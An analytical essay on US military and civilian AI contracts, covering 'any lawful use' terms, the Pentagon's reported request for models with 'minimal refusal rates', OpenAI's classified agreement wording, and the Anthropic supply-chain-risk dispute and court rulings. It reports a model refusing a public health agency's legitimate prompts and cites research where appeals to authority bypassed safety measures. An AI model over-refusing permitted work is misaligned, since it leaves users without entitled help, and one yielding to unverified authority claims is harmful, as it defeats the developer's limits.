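Dario Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. He was attacking a competitor hours after the Pentagon had broken with his own company, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and called it out of date. But the criticism reflects a real difficulty, because a classifier can check a request but often not the operation it is part of. An analyst who asks a model to rank 400 people by their links to a suspect may be tracking a foreign spy network or a protest movement at home, and the names alone may not show which. Similarly, a list of coordinates doesn't show whether an officer will review the targets before anyone fires.

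Tillipman takes the safeguards more seriously and thinks they may be OpenAI's most meaningful protection, because they can block a use when someone attempts it. But she objects that the same agreement allows the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, it is unclear whether OpenAI's discretion over its safeguards or the Pentagon's right to use the model prevails.

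In January, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. By his account, then, keeping the safeguards depends partly on OpenAI having better models than less restrictive competitors.

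### Refusals built into the model

Refusals trained into a model can still apply when an agency gets the model through several intermediaries, and nobody has to enforce them. They also keep working on an air-gapped network. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and cases like this give governments a legitimate argument for looser refusals.

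The Pentagon also recognised that training gives a developer influence over a model it can no longer reach. After backing away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, it argued that the company might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". The district court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would. A secret change would be sabotage, whereas the buyer can test for refusals that the developer discloses before accepting the model. But this also lets the buyer reject a model that refuses too much or demand one that refuses less.

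The Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work, according to a contract document that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit and reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the contract under the same contract number.

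OpenAI says that the document was an earlier draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon denies that any active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and the government's lawyer confirmed that this one was the signed version, then retracted the statement hours later. The update for classified networks, signed on 27 February, has a section with the same heading, but the Pentagon redacted all of its text.

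Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, and OpenAI had to turn the request down. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. It could also have meant a narrower change, since people who plan air strikes need a model that will discuss them. The document doesn't specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove.

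*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* argues that a state should own the refusal rules and activity logs, and treat commercial models as replaceable parts. The state is legally responsible for military action, and an unexpected refusal could endanger soldiers. But under this design, the government could remove a developer's red line whenever it wanted.

Refusals can also fail when nobody has weakened them on purpose. Klyman cites research in which prompts that appealed to authority bypassed models' safety measures. On a military network, such claims of authority would often be true. A model has no way to check whether a general approved a request, and even a genuine order might require something the developer forbids.

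### Which failures does the platform cause?

Anthropic could not have read the prompts or shut Claude down from outside the classified networks even if it had delivered the model to them directly, without Palantir or Amazon in between. The networks' isolation causes both problems, and selling directly would have solved them only if Anthropic had also won the right to keep staff and monitoring tools inside. On a commercial cloud such as Bedrock, however, the platform itself prevents the developer from seeing the prompts. The developer could monitor customers if it ran the service itself, but on Bedrock it has to leave that to Amazon.

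A developer's ability to stop a use of its model depends on who runs the servers. Under JWCC, for example, cloud suppliers keep physical control of their infrastructure even when it handles classified work. A company that owns both the cloud and the model, such as Google, may therefore be able to switch off its model on a network where an independent developer could not. It would still need the right to do so, and Google's reported 2026 agreement doesn't let it veto the Pentagon's lawful operational decisions.

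Intermediaries do the most damage to binding contract text, since a restriction can be dropped between one agreement and the next, as OpenAI's ban apparently was in 2023. Yet Anthropic's restrictions survived in its partners' contracts, and the court noted that they had been the status quo for two years. The Pentagon demanded their removal in autumn 2025, when it began discussing offering Claude on its own portal, GenAI.mil. It made the same demand of OpenAI, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. A direct agreement lets a developer seek a promise from the government itself, but the government may use the negotiation to remove a restriction it had tolerated in another company's contract.

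Neither case is a good test of whether platforms also make it harder for a developer to refuse, because there is no public evidence that Microsoft asked OpenAI to drop its ban, or that Palantir or Amazon pressed Anthropic to give up its red lines.

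## What do US government AI contracts now say about permitted use?

OpenAI's ban on military use apparently did not carry over from its contract with Microsoft to Microsoft's contract with the Pentagon. Since January 2026, the Pentagon has been deliberately removing such restrictions, whoever the supplier is and whatever else it sells. Most of its AI contracts are secret or heavily redacted, but official orders, a lawsuit by The Intercept and OpenAI's announcements have revealed enough to compare the government's demands on companies that sell only models with its demands on cloud suppliers.

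### The order to permit any lawful use

In a memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), Hegseth gave the official in charge of purchasing 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any Pentagon contract "through which AI services are procured". That covers contracts for cloud services, such as JWCC, and for integrators' software, as well as direct purchases of models.

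Other parts of the memo make it harder for a developer to refuse. The Pentagon wants to field new models within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for choosing vendors. JWCC already gave cloud suppliers 30 days to submit new services for security authorisation, so the memo extends a similar expectation to companies that sell only models. A developer that wanted to keep a new model off military networks until it understood the risks would be at a disadvantage. Hegseth also ordered officials to buy systems whose parts other companies can replace without the prime contractor's help. This makes it easier for the government to replace a developer, so it has less to lose by ignoring one.

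A respectable argument for the order is that a government answers to voters and courts for what its army does, and a software company doesn't. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the memo, notes that "any lawful use" language shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. But in the same memo, the Pentagon told vendors to drop their checks and loosened its own. It treated testing, certification and contracting rules as possible "blockers" and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

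It is hard to tell how far officials have carried out the order. The contract language was still unpublished in February, according to *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026), and no standard clause appears to have come out since. The Pentagon has published other model language for AI purchases, but the templates sent to purchasing staff in October deal with President Trump's rules on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in language models (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). The Pentagon has obtained "any lawful use" terms mainly by negotiating with one company at a time. It is not publicly known whether it has also rewritten older contracts, including JWCC.

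### The agreements of July 2025

The Pentagon's AI office had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI six months before the memo, each worth up to $200 million over two years. The four companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Biddle reports on more than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments, many of them heavily redacted.

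Under all four agreements, the companies would advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and take part in crisis simulations. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military missions. A developer might learn from this how the armed forces planned to use its model, but it would not learn what an analyst typed into the model on a given day.

The agreements were vague about limits. Emil Michael told investors at an Amazon Web Services event in February 2026 that the Pentagon had signed all four agreements "without a lot of specificity" (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as use cases. But leaving out a use is weaker than forbidding it, because the customer can ask to add it later.

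Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, doubts that the companies' limits ever meant much, since all four had agreed to refine their models for areas including "autonomous systems". That phrase could describe either a weapon that picks its own targets or a driverless supply truck, so it doesn't by itself contradict a red line. It is more telling that all four contracts use the same language. Only Google already supplied cloud services under JWCC, yet the Pentagon asked all four companies for much the same work.

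#### Minimal refusals

A later version of one of these agreements included the disputed request for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept found the phrase in the definition of "OpenAI Mission Models", which OpenAI was to test and refine for "national security problem sets".

The definition was part of the list of things OpenAI had to deliver, which affects what it requires. A permitted-use clause lets the customer ask for something without breaching the contract, but the model may still refuse. If a contract defines the product as a model that rarely refuses, a cautious model could count as a defective delivery.

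Both sides deny agreeing to the phrase. The government's lawyer retracted the statement that this was the signed version and, days later, promised the correct document without giving a date. The office could have included the wrong file among the hundreds of pages it released, but none of the documents The Intercept received was marked as a draft, so the denials can't be confirmed without the signed text.

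### OpenAI's classified agreement, word by word

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, after a few days of negotiation. The text it disclosed permits any lawful use and requires surveillance and autonomous weapons to comply with existing laws and Pentagon policies. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees backed Anthropic in an open letter, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March, Sam Altman announced amendments. He later admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

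Almost every part of the main new sentence is open to dispute. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", cites the Fourth Amendment (which restricts searches), the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 as examples, and then forbids anyone to use the system "intentionally" for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" might limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids, in which case the Pentagon promised only to obey the law. Or it might note that the ban is itself consistent with the law, in which case the ban covers lawful surveillance too. Suppose an agency wants the model to sort Americans' public posts by which protests they attended, and its lawyers conclude that it needs no warrant. The ban would allow this only on the first reading. Tillipman favours that reading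 because the rest of the disclosed text also defines its limits by legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. OpenAI could reply that courts try to give every contract term some effect, and a promise to obey the law has very little.

The qualifier "intentionally" limits the ban on domestic surveillance. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign agent's contacts and the answer includes profiles of 40 Americans, the Pentagon could say that any surveillance of them was unintended because the analyst was looking for a spy. Some such qualifier is reasonable, since nobody could promise that a model processing foreign intercepts will never produce an American's name. But an official who runs the same search every morning knows what it will return. Tillipman suggests either defining "domestic surveillance" to include such foreseeable results or requiring a set procedure whenever they occur.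 Without one of these, she warns, the qualifier could make the ban ineffective.

*U.S. persons and nationals.* In American surveillance law, a "U.S. person" is mainly a citizen or permanent resident, so the sentence doesn't clearly protect a foreign student in Chicago or someone who has overstayed a visa. But it is broader than OpenAI's published red line in one respect, because it omits the word "mass". Using the model to spy on a single American could therefore breach it.

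OpenAI also says the agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". If that wording works as intended, Congress could later loosen a surveillance statute and the old limits would still bind the Pentagon in its dealings with OpenAI. The wording gives less protection against a new interpretation of an existing statute, because the text of the law would be the same.

The weapons limit may test this arrangement sooner. OpenAI told Biddle that its signed agreement forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the wording it disclosed relies on Pentagon policy. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, within 90 days and to review it every year. After an update, officers might have to follow the new edition for most systems and an older one for OpenAI's. Tillipman points out that without the full agreement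 the public can't tell how OpenAI's freeze would work.

The clearest promise is about who may use OpenAI's models. The company says the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use them without a new agreement. Both sides can tell whether an agency has an account much more easily than they can tell whether an analyst intended to watch someone. But other military offices also analyse intelligence, and the Pentagon and OpenAI could sign a new agreement without telling the public.

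#### Who decides what the words mean

In practice, the official using the model interprets these terms first, with advice from government lawyers. OpenAI might disagree with that interpretation, but Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He said the Pentagon would listen to their technical expertise but did not want their opinions on whether a particular military action was a good idea.

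OpenAI's staff may at least see more than Anthropic's did. The February amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run operations. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain what OpenAI can monitor or block, but the Pentagon redacted all of it. Biddle found no such section in the released Google and xAI contracts, but those documents don't include the companies' classified agreements, so the difference may mean little.

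The amendment is also a rare case of the Pentagon accepting new limits after signing. The Pentagon had just excluded Anthropic, the first developer on its classified networks, and probably didn't want to start over with a third company that week. If so, its need for a replacement gave OpenAI some leverage. OpenAI seems to have used that leverage to change the contract's wording, while the Pentagon kept the general right to any lawful use.

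### What the law provides in a dispute

If OpenAI concluded that an office had broken the surveillance term, its options would depend heavily on the legal form of the contract.

An ordinary federal contract gives the government powers that no private customer has. The government can end the contract even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, which is called termination for convenience. It then pays for completed work and certain closing costs, but usually not for the profit the supplier expected on the remaining work. The supplier has no matching right to leave. If the two sides disagree about the terms, the supplier typically has to keep performing while it brings a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, which may lead to a payment months or years later.

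Money is a poor remedy when an agency crosses a developer's red line. If an agency uses a model to watch protesters, the developer loses no revenue and may even earn more in usage charges, so it would struggle to prove a financial loss. The developer objects to the use itself, which would continue while the claim was pending.

The Pentagon often uses other transaction agreements, a type of contract outside these ordinary rules, for prototypes. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to them, and the parties negotiate their own terms on disputes, termination and remedies. Anthropic's 2025 agreement took this form, according to Tillipman. In March she could not tell which form OpenAI's classified deal took, because OpenAI had called it an agreement, a contract and a deal. Documents released since then suggest that it was also an other transaction agreement, because OpenAI signed it as a new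 version of its 2025 prototype agreement.

Either side could use this freedom if its bargaining position is strong, the developer to obtain a right to suspend service during a dispute and the government to obtain a clause forbidding suspension. OpenAI hasn't published its dispute terms. The two-year agreements expire in mid-2027, when both sides should next have a chance to renegotiate.

Whether a supplier has a duty to keep performing can depend on how the government buys the model. JWCC's work statement refers to the government's standard commercial clause, so a cloud company that sells its own model through JWCC may take on this duty automatically. A developer with a direct prototype agreement takes it on only if it agrees to. Bundling can therefore weaken a supplier's right to stop a use even if nobody mentions red lines in the negotiation.

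### The May 2026 agreements

The seven companies that signed up for classified work in May were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Claw Times, a news site citing The Guardian, reports that all seven accepted "any lawful use". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) gives the number of companies as eight, and the website Live in the Future names Oracle as the eighth. The group therefore includes all four JWCC suppliers. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon's deals since the break with Anthropic appear to give it more control over how it uses the models.

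The Pentagon presented the agreements as protection against dependence on a single supplier. In its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*, it promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Having several suppliers is sensible for a military that must not lose a tool during an operation. It also means that a developer that objects to a use can expect a competitor to be available on the same network.

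The agreements with cloud companies raise another problem because those companies also sell other developers' models. If Amazon promises the Pentagon any lawful use of everything it supplies, it can't honestly include a model whose developer forbids some lawful uses. It would have to leave that model out or persuade the developer to relax its rules. Flow-down normally applies a developer's restrictions to the user, but this kind of promise would put pressure on the developer to accept the government's terms.

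The Pentagon might also be able to use OpenAI's models through Microsoft on looser terms than OpenAI itself negotiated, if Microsoft's agreement covers the OpenAI models it sells and doesn't repeat the March amendment. The contracts are not public, and they may cover only each supplier's own products. But the Pentagon reportedly got around OpenAI's earlier ban through Microsoft in 2023, so it would be worth OpenAI checking.

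### The June order on vendor control

In June the administration moved to limit suppliers' physical ability to interfere with AI systems the government uses. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders military and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their staff depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade such a system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

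The order appears to be written for the case where a supplier shuts off a model during a battle. But a filter that blocks one request also prevents a use, at least for the person who typed it. OpenAI claims full discretion over its safeguards, including the right to update its classifiers. Under a strict reading of the order, OpenAI would need approval before tightening a classifier, and the Pentagon might object to having the classifier at all. A narrower reading would allow the filters because the system as a whole would still be working. The order gives no rule for choosing between these readings.

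The memorandum also directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), takes this to mean companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is a natural reading after the dispute with Anthropic, although the text doesn't define the conduct or how many refusals make a pattern.

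The termination rule also covers contracts on which such a company is a subcontractor. An integrator whose software includes a model from a developer that won't relax its restrictions could therefore lose its own contract because of that developer's conduct. In the bargaining inequality, this puts the whole value of the bundle at risk, and the loss would fall on the integrator, which has the least reason to defend the red line. An integrator would be sensible to choose a more accommodating developer before the question came up.

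Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year where a relationship is necessary for national security. A supplier that the government can't quickly replace might therefore keep its business despite a refusal, but the agency can use that time to find an alternative.

The order is a set of instructions to officials, who still have to write them into each contract. Tillipman told Breaking Defense (2026) that the administration clearly wanted to make contractors and subcontractors easier to remove, and that she was waiting to see "what that looks like in a clause".

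### The civilian clause

GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, at first went further than the Pentagon's published policy. Its March 2026 draft clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The draft would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or model provider's discretionary policies, and would have overridden conflicting terms of service.

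A reseller could hardly have kept a promise to the government that a model would never refuse on policy grounds, because it has no control over how the developer trains the model. Baker Botts notes that a contractor's relationship with the model provider may rest on a standard online agreement that the contractor has no power to negotiate.

GSA dropped both provisions in June, after public comments. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, and only features that the supplier already sells commercially. GSA released the final version at the end of September, and accounts of it don't mention either provision returning.

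The final clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it in November to its schedule contracts, the standing agreements from which agencies order. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause will remain GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which has no set date. Officials may also add the clause to existing contracts.

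The GSA clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, so a supplier can't avoid it by putting the model inside a larger product. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause still takes precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service. A developer's usage policy should still apply where it doesn't conflict with the clause, but that may depend on how an agency describes the work. If an agency orders software to trace named individuals, and the developer's policy forbids tracking people without their consent, the order would probably override the policy. If the agency orders help with drafting letters, it would have a weaker claim to use the same model for tracking.

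This gives a developer a chance to object before work starts, if it sees the order. The developer may not see the order when a reseller or integrator signs it.

GSA is also more supportive of safeguards than the Pentagon is. A contractor has seven days to report any material change that substantially weakens a model's guardrails. The government may suspend its own use of a model at any time, but this protects the public only if officials share the developer's concern.

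### How the clauses affect a red line

The table compares these terms with the four conditions a red line needs. It shows the usual effect of each term on its own, but another clause in the same contract could change that effect.

| Term | Binding text | Sight of the use | Ability to stop it | A refusal the developer can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Removes limits on lawful uses | No direct effect | Removes the contractual reason to stop a lawful use | Rejecting the term may cost the contract |
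| Ban "consistent with applicable laws" | Present, but the Pentagon interprets it first | No direct effect | Depends on other terms | No direct effect |
| Developer runs the safeguards | May conflict with any lawful use | Better, if cleared staff can read the alerts | Better, while the government tolerates it | Depends on how good rival models are |
| Model with minimal refusals | Makes caution a possible breach | No direct effect | Removes most trained refusals | Makes each refusal riskier |
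| No power to disable or degrade | Turns interference into a breach | No direct effect | Removes it, perhaps including some filters | Adds the risk of termination |
| Duty to perform during a dispute | Leaves the limit in place | No direct effect | Delays it | Stopping early may bring damages |
| Termination for convenience | Leaves the limit in place until the contract ends | No direct effect | Gives the developer no right to stop | Lets the government punish a refusal cheaply |
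| Civilian precedence rule | Overrides a conflicting usage policy | No direct effect | Depends on the order | No direct effect |

Only one of these terms helps the developer see how officials use its model. The government's public orders mainly cover permitted use and continuity of service, and a developer has to negotiate monitoring separately.

### The same demand with or without a cloud

The Pentagon demanded an "any lawful use" term from Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which was selling it cloud infrastructure. OpenAI accepted, and Anthropic lost its place as a supplier for refusing. So a government can remove a red line from a contract even when the model isn't bundled with cloud services, if it insists on the same term everywhere and has other companies willing to sell.

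Of the seven companies that signed in May, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had JWCC contracts to protect, and the other four did not. Anthropic, which also had no JWCC contract, is the only developer known to have refused. All three companies with JWCC contracts therefore accepted, as did four of the five without them. We can infer almost nothing about bundling from a difference between such small groups.

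Companies can accept the same general permission and still negotiate different protections, so the specific terms might be more revealing. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google's agreement, which requires it to adjust safety settings on request, is more permissive than OpenAI's. We would expect this if a company with a cloud business to protect bargains less hard.

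Timing explains the difference at least as well as bundling does. OpenAI negotiated in February, when the Pentagon was about to lose its main supplier of classified AI. By the time Google signed in April, OpenAI had already agreed to fill the gap, so the Pentagon could be stricter. xAI, the rival that Altman expected to be most accommodating, had no comparable government cloud business. A better test would compare two agreements that the same company signed at about the same time, one for a model alone and one for a model with infrastructure, but no such pair is public.

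The civilian clause suggests that how a government negotiates may matter more than what else it is buying. GSA published its demand in a draft, where every supplier could object without singling itself out, and then withdrew it. The Pentagon made a similar demand of each company privately, so a company that objected could not know whether its competitors would too.

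## What did the Anthropic dispute show about who has leverage?

Anthropic sold the Pentagon models but no cloud infrastructure, so it had no infrastructure business to lose when it refused to permit every lawful use of Claude. In the bargaining inequality, M was zero. Anthropic had to weigh its red lines only against its model sales and any penalty for refusing. It estimated that the penalty the government chose could have cost it many times the contract's value. Part of that penalty also threatened Anthropic's supply of computing power, because companies that rent servers to Anthropic also work for the Pentagon.

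### From a chatbot portal to an ultimatum

The dispute grew out of talks in autumn 2025 about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI portal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

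The Pentagon had worked under both limits for about two years. Planning a new deployment gave it a chance to reopen the terms, and by then it had agreements with three other developers. The bargaining argument predicts that a customer will make demands at this kind of moment, when it is deciding what to buy next and can buy from someone else.

From early December to early March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. In surveillance work, for example, Claude might collect more information about Americans than the official using it intended. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided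 Anthropic was the wrong one.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and his colleagues. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency.

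Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The 1950 law lets the president direct private companies to meet national defence needs. This contradicted the threat to exclude Claude as too risky to use, because forcing Anthropic to supply it made sense only if the Pentagon considered it too valuable to lose.

Compulsion is a more serious threat to a developer than exclusion, because it removes the option of keeping red lines and accepting the loss of every government customer. Hegseth never carried out the threat of compulsion, so the dispute did not settle whether the Act can force a developer to supply a model on terms it rejects, or to train a new one that refuses less.

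Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that already relied on it. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and went further than the president had.

### The ban on doing business with Anthropic

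Hegseth declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Taken literally, the order barred a bootmaker that sold to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

The order also covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three supply the Pentagon with cloud services under JWCC, and they also supply Anthropic with computing power or sell its models to their own customers. To obey the order as written, each would have had to cut off Anthropic or give up its military business. Anthropic cannot train or run its models without computing power, so losing those suppliers would have endangered the whole company, including the parts that had never dealt with a government.

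Bundling could therefore weaken a red line in a way that the inequality does not capture. Anthropic had no infrastructure business of its own to lose, but the government could try to use the cloud companies' military business to pressure a developer that depended on them, even without a contract with that developer.

It is hard to say how the cloud companies would have responded. A leading AI developer may well spend more with a single cloud company than that company earns from JWCC, and dropping Anthropic would disappoint commercial customers who wanted Claude. But the order applied to all military business, which for these companies is larger than JWCC, and few suppliers want a public fight with the Pentagon. The court's account of the damage includes lost customers but no cloud company that withdrew its servers. Amazon later added new Claude models to Bedrock.

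#### How the government narrowed the order

The government retreated from the literal text when it had to defend that text in court. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), Justice Department lawyers told the district court in March that the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon job. They said contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, although the Pentagon might separately tell them not to.

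On this reading, Amazon could keep renting servers to Anthropic and selling Claude to a bank. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the wider ban.

But Hegseth never withdrew his announcement. At the March hearing, the government's lawyers declined to accept an injunction against the ban, saying that the Pentagon would "take action as needed". The judge, Rita Lin, pointed out that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors and could enforce the ban quietly by giving no new work to companies that ignored it. A company passed over for work would struggle to prove the reason, so a cautious contractor might obey the ban even though the government no longer defends it.

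### What the refusal cost

Other agencies acted on the president's instruction within days. GSA suspended Claude on the AI service it runs for other agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and State Department officials were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). One partner with an Anthropic contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it.

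Trade associations told the court that their members faced a "compliance crisis" because Claude had helped produce work already in their products. A contractor can quickly remove a chatbot from its website, but it may have no record of which lines of code an AI model wrote.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its own Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Even a $2 billion loss would make the penalty (P in the inequality) at least twenty times the contract's yearly value.

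These figures come from Anthropic, which wanted an injunction, but the government did not rebut them. It replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring and its valuation had risen. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures on 26 March, before both increases, and GSA had restored access to Claude a week later.

But Lin's injunction left in place Hegseth's exclusion of Anthropic under a second law, which an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage military AI during an active conflict. So Anthropic grew while the Pentagon was still excluding it. This suggests that it could do without the Pentagon as a customer, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have survived a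 boycott by every company that sells to the military.

Anthropic knew much of this when it refused, since Hegseth had described the penalty two days earlier. It may have expected him to back down or a court to stop him. If a $3 billion penalty has a one-in-three chance of surviving in court, its expected cost is $1 billion. Courts can therefore reduce the expected cost of keeping a red line if they act before customers leave.

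### Two laws and two rulings

The designation led to two lawsuits because Hegseth relied on two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court.

| | Section 3252 (Title 10) | Section 4713 (Title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2011 defence act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
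| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

#### The district court's decision for Anthropic

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" in their announcements, and Michael's memorandum justifying the designation complained about its conduct in the press. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and, during that time, had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody there had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute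 became public.

She also held that Section 3252 did not fit the facts. Congress wrote it to deal with covert acts, such as an enemy hiding malicious code in a component, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms. The Pentagon had not followed the required steps either. It gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and did not explain why milder measures, such as ending the contract, would fail. Michael assessed the risk while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's own rules assign that assessment to its head of intelligence.

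The government's other actions made its stated fear hard to believe. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to treat it as essential to national defence. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a new contract.

Lin blocked the designation, the ban on contractors' dealings and most agencies' compliance with the president's order. But she stressed that the Pentagon could still choose its AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Her ruling protects a developer from some punishments for refusing, but doesn't give it a right to keep the government as a customer.

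#### The appeals court's decision for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Writing for the majority, Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks the company disapproves of, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A disagreement had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. This left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as it needed.

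The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It concluded that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI.

The laws' wording explains some of the disagreement, since the 2018 law doesn't require an adversary. But the judges also read the same events differently. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation and that nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop it. The majority cared more that the question had come up at all. The refusals presumably include those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin treated as a fault that Anthropic had helped to fix.

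The majority's reasoning is a problem for any developer with a red line, because trained refusals are often its best remaining protection on a network it cannot see. Under this ruling, those refusals can help justify excluding the developer as a security risk, even if it discloses them and the customer can test for them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The majority's view of AI had been apparent at the May hearing, when Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. But that argument applies to every large language model, and the government had conceded in the other case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. If opacity and distrust are enough to justify the label, an official can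 apply it to whichever AI supplier they choose to distrust.

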